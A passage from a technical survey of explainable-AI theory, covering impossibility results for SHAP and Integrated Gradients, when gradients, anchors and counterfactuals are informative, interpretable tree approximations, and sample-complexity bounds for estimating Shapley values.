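The construction extends to several features by summing one-feature functions. By linearity and completeness, each feature's score is the value of its function at the input minus that function's average, so the same adjustment works for each feature separately. It is no harder to produce misleading scores from Integrated Gradients with a single baseline point. If the baseline is 0, it is enough to choose a neighbourhood that excludes 0 and a model that falls within that neighbourhood but equals −0.2 at 0.

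A smaller neighbourhood doesn't help the user, because it leaves more of the baseline where the model can be adjusted. Moving the baseline closer to $x$ can help. If the baseline is a single point $x'$ next to $x$ and the model has one feature, the score is $f(x)-f(x')$, which correctly compares the model's outputs at the two points.

### Recourse and irrelevant features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical questions. The first, recourse, is whether a user would do better by raising or lowering a feature, which means comparing the model's behaviour just above the current value with its behaviour just below. The second is whether a feature is locally spurious, meaning the model doesn't respond to it near the input. Both depend only on the model's behaviour near the input, so the same construction applies. All four models below use the uniform baseline and the input 0.1.

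| Output between −0.1 and 0.3 | Output elsewhere | Score at 0.1 | Effect of a small increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $x$ | 0.1 | Raises the output |
| $-x$ | −0.225 | 0.1 | Lowers the output |
| 0 | −0.125 | 0.1 | None |
| $x$ | 0.1 | 0 | Raises the output |

To get a higher output, a user should increase the feature in the first model and decrease it in the second. Neither small change would change the third model's output. The fourth model responds to the feature as strongly as the first, but its score is zero.

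The recourse theorem of Fokkema and colleagues in the previous section assumes a known model and holds because good advice must jump between neighbouring inputs. The difficulty here arises even at a fixed input, because the user can't tell from the scores which model produced them, so giving up continuity doesn't solve it.

Many people read a positive score as a sign that increasing the feature would raise the output. This rule is unreliable even for two familiar functions. For $f(x)=x$ with the uniform baseline, the score is $x$, which is negative for half of all inputs although the output always rises with $x$. Dividing the score by the difference between the feature and its average corrects this, and for linear models it recovers the slope exactly. But for $f(x)=x^2$, the average output is 1/3 and the score is $x^2-1/3$. The inputs $x$ and $-x$ get the same score but have opposite slopes,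 so the score has the wrong sign at exactly one of them, and therefore for half of all inputs. With the same correction, the sign is wrong for 58% of inputs. The rule fails because the score compares the output with an average over distant inputs, and whether an output is above average is little indication of whether it would rise or fall as the feature increases.

### What the gradient can settle

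The gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient can be used to answer a question about how fast the output changes near $x$, provided the neighbourhood is small enough. Their proof, in the appendix, uses the definition of a derivative. For any differentiable model, the change in output divided by the change in the feature approaches the gradient as the change in the feature shrinks. The proof uses this limit to set the size of the neighbourhood, which therefore depends on the model.

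That makes the result weaker than it may look beside the impossibility theorem, which holds for a neighbourhood chosen in advance. Consider the model

$$f(x)=-x+0.02\,\sin\bigl(100(x-0.1)\bigr).$$

At 0.1, the model with the sine term has a slope of +1, the same as $f(x)=x$. But the sine term never exceeds 0.02, so the model's output falls by about 0.2 between 0.1 and 0.3. A user who sees only a gradient of 1 can't tell these models apart, and for a neighbourhood of this size, a test based on the gradient does no better than guessing in the worst case.

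A guarantee also requires a limit on how quickly the slope can change. If the slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit and equals $g>0$ at the input, the output must rise everywhere within a distance of $g/\beta$. For the wavy model, $\beta$ is 200, so the gradient guarantees a rise only within 0.005 of the input. Taking a different approach, Günther and colleagues similarly prove that gradients are uninformative about differentiable models in general but become informative if they are bounded and can't change arbitrarily fast.

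The gradient still has one advantage over SHAP for local questions. If a differentiable model has a nonzero slope at an input, the sign of the gradient correctly shows whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the output within some neighbourhood of that input, even if the user doesn't know how large the neighbourhood is. The sign of a SHAP value can be wrong however small the neighbourhood is, as it is for $x^2$ at 0.3.

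### Scores from trained networks

The falling model in the example was built to mislead, and training might never produce anything like it. A worst-case theorem can hold even if an attribution method gives good answers for nearly every network in use.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore used ROC curves to test how well attribution methods answered yes-or-no questions about trained networks' behaviour near test inputs. An ROC curve plots the share of true "yes" cases that a method identifies against the share of "no" cases that it wrongly marks "yes", as the score required for a "yes" varies. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, and a good test gives a curve well above it.

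SHAP and Integrated Gradients stayed close to the diagonal in almost all cases. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input sometimes did better on tabular data. Because these results are averages over ordinary networks, they suggest that the misleading cases are common, which the theorem can't establish. However, the experiment covers only neural networks and not, for example, the tree ensembles on which many people use SHAP, and a different question about the model could give a different result.

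For a precisely stated question, the paper recommends the more direct approach of querying the model repeatedly near the input and examining its outputs.

### Two ways around the theorem

*InstaSHAP* (2025) objects that the comparison is unfair to SHAP because the tests concern a whole neighbourhood of inputs, while a SHAP score at one input describes only that input. It proposes treating the score as a function of the feature's value and reading the model's behaviour from the shape of that function.

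This works for the rising and falling models above. If the feature moves from 0.1 to 0.2, the rising model's score goes from 0.1 to 0.2, while the falling model's score drops from 0.1 to 0. In each model, the change in the score equals the change in the output, because the average cancels. The same holds for any sum of one-feature functions.

Comparing a feature's SHAP scores across inputs can give the wrong direction for its effect when features interact. Let the model be $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ averages 0 and $x_2$ is independently either 1 or −5 with equal probability. SHAP gives the first feature a score of $\tfrac12x_1(x_2-2)$. For someone with $x_2=1$, the output is $x_1$, but the score is $-x_1/2$, so the score falls as the output rises. This happens because SHAP averages the feature's effect for that person, $x_1$, with its average effect across the population, $-2x_1$. The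 comparison also requires scores at several inputs, and a rejected applicant usually gets a single explanation.

Another way to avoid the theorem is to use a method that is neither complete nor linear. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes such a method for language models, which scores parts of the network for their contribution to an output. The method learns which parts to keep for a given budget and replaces the rest with their values from another run. This choice depends only on how the scores compare with each other, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it. The total of the scores therefore has no fixed relation to the output, and the method isn't complete. It isn't linear either. When there is only one part to score, there is nothing to compare it with, and its score stays at the starting value of 0. If the method were linear, every score would then have to be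 0.

The impossibility theorem therefore does not apply to this method. This is not evidence for the method, since random scores would also lack both properties. Someone would still have to prove, or show by testing, that its scores can be used to answer a particular question.

### A zero average does not license dropping a feature

A more modest use of attribution scores is to find features that don't matter. Earlier examples showed that a zero score at a single input isn't enough to establish this. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews further cases, including continuous models with misleading SHAP scores, so sudden jumps in the output aren't the cause of the misleading scores.

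Such zeros may be coincidences that disappear over many inputs. Scientists often average a feature's absolute SHAP scores over a whole dataset and treat the result as the feature's overall importance. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) lists examples from several fields. One group predicting people's physiological age used these averages to pick the top 20 of 48 variables, and another picked 4 of 32 features for a study of wastewater treatment. Most of these scientists used the averages to decide what to study further and were cautious about removing features outright.

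The paper defines discarding a feature as safe if the model gives the same output to any two inputs in the data that differ only in that feature. An average score of zero does not guarantee this for interventional SHAP, the version that draws the free features independently of the fixed ones. In the paper's counterexample, the data lie on a ring in the plane, and the first feature scores exactly zero at every point of the ring, although the output clearly varies with it.

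A version with four data points is small enough to check by hand. The points are (−1,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), all equally common. The table gives the model's output for every combination of values, with the data points in bold.

| | $x_1=-1$ | $x_1=0$ | $x_1=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2=1$ | 3 | **0** | −3 |
| $x_2=0$ | **−1** | 0 | **1** |
| $x_2=-1$ | 3 | **0** | −3 |

On the data, the output is simply $x_1$. Now compute the scores at (1,0). The average output over the data is 0. If only the first feature is fixed at 1, the second is 0 half of the time and ±1 otherwise, so the average is half of 1 plus half of −3, which is −1. If only the second feature is fixed at 0, the average is 0. With both fixed, the output is 1. The first feature's score is therefore

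$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(-1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=0.$$

By completeness, the second feature gets the entire score of 1. The calculation at (−1,0) is the same with the signs reversed, and both scores are 0 at the other two points. SHAP therefore gives a score of 0 at every data point to the one feature that determines the output on the data.

The corner values of 3 and −3 cause this. No data point lies in a corner, but SHAP evaluates the model there when it mixes values from different points, so the outputs there can be chosen to cancel the feature's visible effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their examples with a linear program, which works because SHAP scores are linear in the model's outputs. The program requires the first feature's scores to be zero on the data and maximizes the difference between the outputs at two chosen inputs that differ only in that feature. They note that earlier work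 exploited SHAP's use of inputs outside the data to make an unfair model look fair.

### Averaging over shuffled data

Averaging the scores over the mixed inputs as well fixes this problem. This means averaging over the product of the marginals, where each feature keeps its own distribution but is independent of the others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature's interventional SHAP score is zero at every input in the support of this distribution if and only if the model's output does not depend on the feature anywhere in that support. The theorem holds for any model, however complex.

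Their general proof uses Lie algebras, but with two features a few lines of algebra are enough. Write $v_1(x_1)$ for the average output with the first feature fixed, $v_2(x_2)$ for the average with the second fixed, and $m$ for the average with nothing fixed. If the first feature's score is zero everywhere, then

$$f(x_1,x_2)=v_2(x_2)+m-v_1(x_1).$$

Averaging both sides over the second feature turns the left side into $v_1(x_1)$ and, on the right, turns $v_2$ into a constant. So $v_1(x_1)$ equals a constant minus itself and doesn't vary with $x_1$. Then the right side of the original equation doesn't vary with $x_1$ either, so the model's output doesn't depend on the first feature. The averaging step needs the equation to hold for every combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$, including those missing from the data, so it fails if the score is zero only at the data points.

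In practice, users can get the product distribution by shuffling each column of the data table separately. This preserves each feature's own distribution but removes any dependence between features, because each row now combines values from randomly chosen rows of the original table. Users can then run unmodified SHAP software on the shuffled table. In the four-point example, a large shuffled table contains rows such as (1,1), where the first feature's score is −2. That feature's average absolute score rises from 0 to 1/2.

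The second feature also averages 1/2 on the shuffled table, even though one could safely discard it on the original data, where the output is just $x_1$. A zero average therefore guarantees that a feature is dispensable, but a large one may reflect only how the model treats combinations that never occur. The average also doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output, so it wouldn't distinguish the rising model from the falling one.

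Real averages are rarely exactly zero. For a model with $d$ features and outputs between 0 and 1, Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if the average absolute score over the product distribution $\mu^*$ is at most $\epsilon$, there is a function $g$ that doesn't use the feature and satisfies

$$\int\bigl(f(x)-g(x)\bigr)^2\,d\mu^*(x)<d^2\epsilon.$$

The factor $d^2$ arises because the score gives the model's own output a weight of only $1/d$. Recovering the model from its scores can therefore magnify an error by up to $d$, and the error is then squared. Averaging the model's output over random values of the feature gives a suitable $g$, since no function that ignores that feature has a smaller squared error under $\mu^*$.

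The bound is informative only when the scores are very small. A function that always returns 1/2 already has a mean squared error of at most 1/4, so $d^2\epsilon$ must be below 1/4 for the theorem to add anything. This means $\epsilon$ must be under 0.0025 with 10 features, and under about 0.0001 with the 48 variables of the physiological age study. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

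The error is also an average over shuffled data, and it can be larger on the original data. Suppose that two features are always equal and take 100 equally common values. The original data cover only 100 of the 10,000 combinations in the product distribution $\mu^*$, so in the worst case the mean squared error on the original data is 100 times the error on the shuffled data. If the features are instead continuous, the original data have probability zero under $\mu^*$, and a small positive error under $\mu^*$ puts no limit on the error on the original data, which is the error that matters to the user.

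Computing exact SHAP scores is usually too slow, so most people use KernelSHAP, which estimates them with a weighted linear regression on randomly chosen sets of features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar bound directly for KernelSHAP's output on the shuffled table, with $\epsilon$ replaced by $\epsilon+\eta$, so they don't need to show that its estimates are close to the true scores. Here $\eta$ is the gap between the average computed from the sample and the value it approaches as the sample grows. They cite theoretical and experimental evidence that this gap is small but don't bound it themselves, so a user can't determine from the theorem alone how large the table must be.

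## Theorems on when an explanation narrows down a model's behaviour

The random-guessing theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to one question at a time, such as whether the output rises with a feature near the input. Günther and colleagues study the more general question of whether an explanation lets the user conclude anything about the model's outputs on other inputs. They define this precisely and apply the definition to gradients, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals. They started from a conjecture that a model with useful local explanations at every input must already be simple. Their paper first appeared in August 2025 as *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. The November 2026 revision changed the title and the central definition, and the results below use the new definition.

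### What an explanation rules out

The user knows that the model $f$ belongs to a model class $\mathcal F$. They first receive the prediction $f(x_0)$ and then an explanation $\mathcal E(f,x_0)$. Two sets describe what they know at each stage:

$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}:\mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}$$

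The model could be any function in $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ after the prediction, and any function in $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ after the explanation. An input can have several valid anchors or counterfactuals, so for these methods $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ contains every function for which the reported explanation would be valid.

An explanation is non-trivial if $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ is smaller than $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$, which means that it rules out at least one function. To be informative, it must also rule out some behaviour on data. Draw a random sample $S$ of $n$ inputs, and let $\mathcal F|_S$ be the set of all lists of outputs that functions in $\mathcal F$ can produce on it. The explanation is informative for samples of size $n$ if

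$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0.$$

In words, there is some chance of drawing a sample for which the explanation excludes a list of outputs that the prediction allows. A method is informative for a class if this condition holds for every model in the class and almost every input once the sample size $n$ is large enough. The method is fully uninformative if the condition holds for no sample size.

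An explanation that only repeats the prediction is trivial, because the two sets are then equal. Gradients of decision trees show why the definition needs more than non-triviality. A tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so the gradient is zero at almost every input. A reported gradient of zero rules out the trees that jump exactly at $x_0$, where no gradient exists. But for each of these there is another tree that jumps very close to $x_0$ instead and gives the same outputs on the sample. The gradient is therefore non-trivial but uninformative, which matches the intuition that it is useless for trees.

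How informative an explanation is also depends on what the user already knows. If the user knows that the model is linear, the gradient and the prediction together determine the whole model. If the user also knows that the slope is 1 in every feature, the gradient adds nothing. The gradient is also fully uninformative if the class of possible models includes linear functions with tiny wiggles added, like the sine term in the previous section.

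### Results for four methods

The results on trees, gradients and counterfactuals apply to data distributions with a positive density, so every feature is continuous and no region of the input space is empty.

| Explanation | Fully uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with a limit on the slope; polynomials of any degree | Functions with limits on the slope and on how fast it changes; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
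| Interventional SHAP | Trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | Trees of depth at most $K$ |
| Interventional SHAP, for functions constant on the cells of a known grid | Data on the diagonal only, average output known to be 0 | Data spread over all cells |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | Trees of any depth | Trees of depth at most $K$ |
| Anchor with precision 1 | – | Trees of any depth |
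| Counterfactual, any input with a different label | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions | Trees of depth at most $K$; functions with a limit on the slope, if the counterfactual's score is reported |
| Counterfactual, provably the nearest | – | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions |

The result on sums of one-feature trees is perhaps the most surprising, because researchers usually consider such additive models SHAP's best case, since each feature's score depends only on its own function. But a tree of unlimited depth can give one output at an income of £30,000 and any other output at £30,001, so its value at one income doesn't constrain its value at the next. On the diagonal, where two features are always equal, SHAP fails because it also uses combinations that never occur in the data, as in the four-point example of the previous section.

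A counterfactual reveals much more about a model when it is guaranteed to be the nearest one. The earlier loan applicant was refused at £30,000 but would be accepted at £45,000. If income is the only feature and £45,000 is provably the nearest accepted income, the bank must refuse everyone between £15,000 and £45,000. Without that guarantee, the applicant learns only that the bank accepts an income of £45,000. They can conclude more if the bank also reports the score at £45,000 and a limit on the score's slope. With a score of 0.2 and a slope of at most 0.1 per £1,000, the score stays positive between £43,000 and £47,000.

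The usual heuristic searches aren't guaranteed to find the nearest input. Finding the shortest change to any single feature is easier, but Günther and colleagues report that this explanation is also uninformative for complex classes. With several features, the search covers only a few lines through the input, one for each feature, and a random sample almost never contains a point on them.

### Altering a model between the sampled inputs

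All the negative results have a similar proof. It starts with an arbitrary function $g$ that agrees with the prediction, and an arbitrary finite sample. It then changes $g$ in regions small enough to leave the sampled outputs unchanged, until $g$ has the reported explanation. If this is always possible, the explanation rules out no behaviour on the sample that is consistent with the prediction.

For the gradient, let the true model be $f(x)=x$ and the input $x_0=0$, so the reported slope is 1. The function $g(x)=-x$ has the same output at 0 but the opposite slope. If the nearest sampled input lies at a distance $r$, define

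$$\tilde g(x)=\begin{cases}-x+2x\,(1-x^2/r^2)^2 & \text{if } |x|<r\\ -x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This function is differentiable, has a slope of 1 at 0 and equals $-x$ at every sampled input. A larger sample makes $r$ smaller but never zero. A limit on the slope doesn't prevent this either, because a fine ripple can produce the right slope at 0 without exceeding that limit elsewhere.

The construction fails only if the slope can't change too quickly. If it changes by at most $\beta$ per unit, then

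$$\bigl|f(x)-f(x_0)-f'(x_0)(x-x_0)\bigr|\le\tfrac{\beta}{2}(x-x_0)^2.$$

If the output at 0 is 0, the slope there is 1 and $\beta=1$, then the output at 0.5 must lie between 0.375 and 0.625. This rules out $-x$, whose output at 0.5 is −0.5.

SHAP averages over distant inputs, so it needs a different alteration. But apart from the model's overall average, the scores at $x_0$ depend only on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with $x_0$. When features are continuous, a random sample almost never includes such an input. A deep tree can therefore put a tiny box around each sampled input, give that box any output, and use one more box to restore the overall average. Restoring the average isn't always possible. If outputs can't exceed 1 and the model always returns 1, the SHAP scores imply that the average is 1, so almost every input must get 1.

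An anchor with perfect precision allows no exceptions to its rule, but one with a precision of 95% allows exceptions that make up 5% of the probability under the rule. However many inputs the user samples, small enough boxes around them fit within this 5%. The anchor is therefore consistent even with a sample in which every input under the rule has the wrong label.

### Counting the leaves of a shallow tree

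A tree of limited depth has a limited number of leaves. Suppose the bank's model is a tree that uses only income and applies at most two yes-or-no tests to each applicant. It then has at most four leaves, each covering an unbroken range of incomes and giving one output. One leaf covers the refusal at £30,000, so up to three remain for other incomes. Any combination of outputs is therefore still possible for three other applicants earning £10,000, £15,000 and £20,000, including accept, refuse, accept.

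The counterfactual at £45,000 takes up a second leaf, so only two values remain free. In order of income, the labels would now be accept, refuse, accept, refuse, accept. No two neighbours have the same label, so the tree would need five leaves. The counterfactual therefore rules out an outcome that the prediction alone allowed. The same holds for any three incomes close to these, so a random sample has a positive chance of revealing the difference.

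This is some information, but not much, because few people would have expected the excluded pattern from a bank anyway. For a tree of depth $K$, the prediction leaves $2^K-1$ values free and the counterfactual leaves $2^K-2$, so the counterfactual rules out nothing on samples of fewer than $2^K-1$ inputs. That is 1,023 inputs for depth 10 and more than a million for depth 20. A method can therefore be informative in the formal sense and still give an applicant almost no information. Günther and colleagues call informativeness a necessary but insufficient condition for a good explanation, and they leave the question of how much information an explanation carries to future work.

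### Many explanations and an earlier definition

The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, with one exception for anchors. Each explanation requires changing the model only in its own small region, and these regions can be kept separate. For SHAP, the inputs that share a feature value with any of the explained inputs still have zero probability. The user learns the model's prediction for each explained input, but the explanations add nothing beyond these predictions.

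This is compatible with the previous section's theorem that a feature is dispensable if its average SHAP score over shuffled data is zero. That theorem requires the average over the whole distribution to be zero, which no finite number of explanations can establish with certainty.

Overlapping anchors are the exception, because two imperfect anchors can combine into a perfect one. Suppose that 90% of the inputs under one rule get the label "accept". A narrower rule covers a fifth of the same inputs, and half of those get "refuse". These refusals make up the full 10% that do not get "accept", so almost every input under the first rule but outside the narrower one must get "accept".

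The 2025 version of the paper defined informativeness through Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels:

$$R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\,\sup_{g\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(x_i)$$

Each $\sigma_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the expectation is over the labels and the sample. Under this older definition, an explanation was informative if $R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}})$ was smaller than $R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}})$. Any explanation that meets the older definition also meets the current one, because two classes that can produce the same outputs on almost every sample have the same complexity. The converse fails for shallow trees whose outputs can be any number, because SHAP rules out some lists of outputs but both complexities are infinite. The current definition is easier to satisfy, which makes the negative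 results stronger. The positive results hold under both definitions, provided the trees in the SHAP result have bounded outputs.

### How far the conclusion reaches

The definition counts only what a user can rule out with certainty, which is its most debatable feature. If a user draws ten new inputs that satisfy the rule of the earlier anchor with 95% precision, the chance that all ten get the other label is $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion. A user who bets on the anchor's label will be right 95% of the time. Most people would call that information, but under the theorem the anchor is fully uninformative for deep trees because the other outcome remains possible. Günther and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and hope to extend their framework to users who rule out functions with high probability.

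Trained models may also be much simpler than their class allows. For example, training is unlikely to produce a tree with a separate tiny box around each point of some future sample. The framework covers whole classes of functions, as learning theory usually does, because the user doesn't know which function they are facing. If they know that the model is smooth, they can use a smaller class, and the explanation may become informative. But they can't use knowledge such as "training usually gives smooth functions", because the framework can't treat one function in the class as more likely than another. The 2025 version notes that some accurate image classifiers have low curvature, so limiting how fast the slope changes need not make a model useless.

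The results also depend on the assumption that features are continuous. Many tables contain categories or whole numbers, and then other people do share exact values with the applicant. If the number of possible inputs is finite, a large enough sample has some chance of containing all of them, and every non-trivial explanation becomes informative. But 20 features of ten values each give $10^{20}$ possible inputs, so this may make little practical difference. The 2025 version claimed that the results also applied to images, but the revised paper limits its claims to tabular data and leaves text and large language models for later.

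The original title was stronger than the theorems justify. Perfect anchors and provably nearest counterfactuals are informative for trees of any depth, so informative explanations do exist for complex functions, though they are hard to obtain. The 2025 text also called explaining arbitrarily complex functions at single inputs "doomed to fail" and expressed doubt that current methods were appropriate under the EU's AI Act. The revision accepts that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging code. It describes the problem as arising mainly in high-risk uses, where people want to draw reliable conclusions about other inputs. The problem remains there even if the provider is honest, because the theorems don't assume cheating.

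Günther and colleagues argue that an explanation has to do more than give the reason for a single decision, because the methods themselves examine the model at other inputs and people use the results to draw conclusions about them. For example, a doctor may read SHAP scores as a guide to what would happen if a patient's blood pressure fell, which is a claim about a different input.

An explanation can be highly informative about a model without helping someone make a decision. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, study a decision-maker who wants to know something about the world, such as whether a patient needs a biopsy. They prove that an ideal Bayesian agent who has the patient's features and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from the two. The agent knows how features and disease are related, so it could already work out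 everything the explanation conveys about the disease.

Real doctors overlook things, so an explanation that adds no information can still help them use the information they already have. However, Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. Günther and colleagues say that no presentation can supply missing information. This is true of information about the model, but a doctor who only needs a reminder to look at one corner of an X-ray may not need that information.

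### Reporting a bound with the explanation

Günther and colleagues propose that developers report a property of the model together with the explanation. For a tree, this could be its maximum depth, and for a smooth model, a limit on how fast its slope changes. The user then only has to consider a smaller class of models, for which the same explanation is informative.

A developer who can't give a limit on how fast the gradient changes across the whole model could give one that holds near the input. They would report the gradient with a radius $r$ and a number $\delta$ such that the gradients at any two points within $r$ of the input differ by at most $\delta$ times the distance between the points. This addition makes gradients informative for all continuously differentiable functions with a limit on the slope, a class for which the gradient alone is fully uninformative.

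The benefit depends on how tight the bound is. A bank that truthfully reports a maximum depth of 50 meets the formal condition, but its counterfactual rules out nothing on any sample smaller than about $10^{15}$ inputs. The user also has to trust the bound or have someone verify it, and auditing explanations from outside is difficult.

### When a complex function has a simple approximation

A developer could publish a simple model that closely imitates the complex one, instead of explaining single outputs. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask when such a model exists. They approximate a yes-or-no classifier $c$ with decision trees whose questions come from a class $\mathcal H$ of simple rules, and they use a tree's depth to measure how hard it is to read.

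The classifier is approximable if, for every data distribution and every error $\varepsilon>0$, some finite tree disagrees with it on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs. It is interpretable if, for all small enough $\varepsilon$, the depth needed also has a bound that depends only on $\varepsilon$, not on the distribution.

Suppose a decision tree has to classify points in the plane by whether they lie inside a disk. If each test checks only which side of a vertical line a point is on, the tree can't separate points inside the disk from points directly above it, so the disk isn't approximable. If the tests can use any straight lines, the tree can reach any accuracy, but it needs more and more tests as the data crowd closer to the circle, so the disk is approximable but not interpretable. Suppose instead that no data fall in a thin ring just outside the disk. A polygon whose boundary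 lies in the ring then classifies every input correctly, and a tree can check its sides one by one. Eight sides are enough if the ring's width is 10% of the disk's radius, and 23 if it is 1%.

One might expect many degrees between these cases, with the depth growing slowly for some classifiers and fast for others. The main theorem excludes them when $\mathcal H$ has finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a largest number of points that the rules in $\mathcal H$ can label in every possible way. Every classifier then falls into exactly one of three groups:

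- It is not approximable.
- It is approximable but not interpretable.
- A fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

The proof has two cases, depending on whether trees of some fixed depth $d$ can do slightly better than a coin flip on every distribution of inputs, say with an error of at most 40%. If no depth is enough, then for each depth there is a distribution on which every tree of that depth has a larger error, and a suitable mixture of these distributions rules out any limit on the depth. If some $d$ is enough, a result from game theory shows that, for any finite set of inputs, trees of depth $d$ can be weighted so that at least 60% of the weight is correct at each input. A majority vote among a fixed number of these trees then classifies the whole set correctly, and a single larger tree can carry out the vote. The number of trees in the vote doesn't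 depend on the desired accuracy, so the depth of the larger tree doesn't either.

Which group a rule falls into depends heavily on which tests the tree may use. For example, a bank might accept anyone whose income exceeds their debts. A tree that can compare the two needs only one test. An ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time, and for such trees this rule is approximable but not interpretable. This is because each applicant whose income is just above their debts can be paired with one whose figures are reversed, with the pairs spread out so that no single threshold splits more than one pair. A tree of depth 10 has at most 1,023 thresholds, so with 100,000 pairs it gives both applicants the same decision in almost every pair and gets one of them wrong, for an error of over 49%.

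A fixed depth can also be large. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, so a large enough tree of linear questions can reproduce its yes-or-no decisions exactly. Every such classifier therefore belongs to the third group, although the tree may be far too large to read.

Bressan and colleagues prove that if $\mathcal H$ has infinite VC dimension, the depth an interpretable classifier needs grows at most logarithmically in $1/\varepsilon$. They don't know whether a fixed depth is always enough in this case too. Their theorems show only that a suitable tree exists, not how much data and computation it takes to find one.

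## How many queries or samples it takes to find and check a faithful explanation

The number of data points or model queries needed to guarantee a stated accuracy with a stated confidence is called the sample complexity, and it depends on the task. Computing SHAP scores requires running the model on many altered inputs, and the sample complexity grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. A user with a precise question about the model can skip the scores and query the model at suitable inputs instead. An auditor who receives explanations from a company has to compare them with the company's decisions. For both direct queries and audits, the sample complexity can grow exponentially with the number of features.

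### Estimating SHAP scores

KernelSHAP, introduced earlier, avoids evaluating $v(S)$ for all $2^d$ sets of features. It relies on the fact that, among all scores that satisfy completeness, the Shapley values minimise

$$\sum_{0<|S|<d} w(|S|)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad w(s)=\frac{1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}.$$

For AND with two fair coins, fixing either feature alone adds 1/4 to the average output, but the two scores must add up to 3/4. The best compromise is 3/8 each, as before, which is 1/8 more than either feature adds alone.

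KernelSHAP solves this regression on a random sample of sets, drawing each set with probability proportional to $w$. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, call this choice heuristic. Their method, Leverage SHAP, draws sets in proportion to their leverage scores, which measure how strongly each data point in a regression can influence the fit. There are too many sets to compute all $2^d$ scores one by one, but they prove that a set of size $s$ has a leverage score of exactly $1/\binom{d}{s}$. The algorithm can therefore pick a size between 1 and $d-1$ uniformly at random and then pick a random set of that size. With ten features, KernelSHAP draws sets of size one almost three times as often as sets of size five, while Leverage SHAP draws both equally often.

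The theorem bounds the misfit, meaning the sum that the regression minimises. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the misfit of the estimated scores $\tilde\phi$ is at most $1+\epsilon$ times the misfit of the exact ones if the algorithm evaluates $v$ on

$$m=O\!\left(d\log\frac d\delta+\frac{d}{\epsilon\delta}\right)$$

sets, where $O$ leaves out constant factors. A user cares more about the error in the scores themselves, and for that the theorem implies

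$$\|\tilde\phi-\phi\|^2\le\epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2.$$

Here $\gamma$ compares the misfit of the exact scores with how much those scores differ between features. If each feature adds the same amount to every set it joins, $\gamma$ is 0 and the estimate is exact. If the model relies mostly on interactions, $\gamma$ is large and reaching the same accuracy takes more evaluations. In Musco and Witter's experiments, the error grew with $\gamma$. They point out that guaranteeing a small relative error for every model is NP-hard, so a factor like $\gamma$ is probably unavoidable.

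Musco and Witter tested Leverage SHAP on tree ensembles, for which exact SHAP scores are available. With ten model evaluations per feature, the mean relative squared error on the dataset with the largest errors was 0.118 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version in the SHAP software library and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. Across eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the optimised version. However, the code used in these tests fixes the number of feature sets of each size, whereas the theorem assumes that this number is random. Musco and Witter believe the guarantee still holds but have not proved it.

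They note that Chen and colleagues (2025) have since proved guarantees for KernelSHAP as well. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) finds that on the order of $d\log^4 d$ samples for KernelSHAP and $d\log^2 d$ for Leverage SHAP are enough for the leading term of the error to dominate the rest. Both are upper bounds, so they don't prove that KernelSHAP needs more samples than Leverage SHAP.

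Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, give a bound with explicit constants. If $v$ always lies between $-C$ and $C$, then

$$\frac{4\,d\,D^*C^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac2\delta$$

evaluations keep the distance between the estimated and exact lists of scores below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For Shapley values, $D^*$ is less than 10 however many features there are. The algorithm also needs memory for only about $d$ numbers, whereas some earlier ones needed $d^2$. Greater confidence is cheap under this bound. Reducing $\delta$ from 5% to 0.5% takes about 60% more evaluations, while it multiplies the last term of the Leverage SHAP bound by ten.

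Suppose outputs lie between −1 and 1 and a developer wants a total error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. For 100 features, the formula gives 1.2 million evaluations, compared with about $10^{30}$ for the exact calculation. For ten features, it gives 72,000, although the exact calculation needs only 1,024. The bound has to hold for the worst-case value function, and the tree experiments show that real models can need far fewer evaluations.

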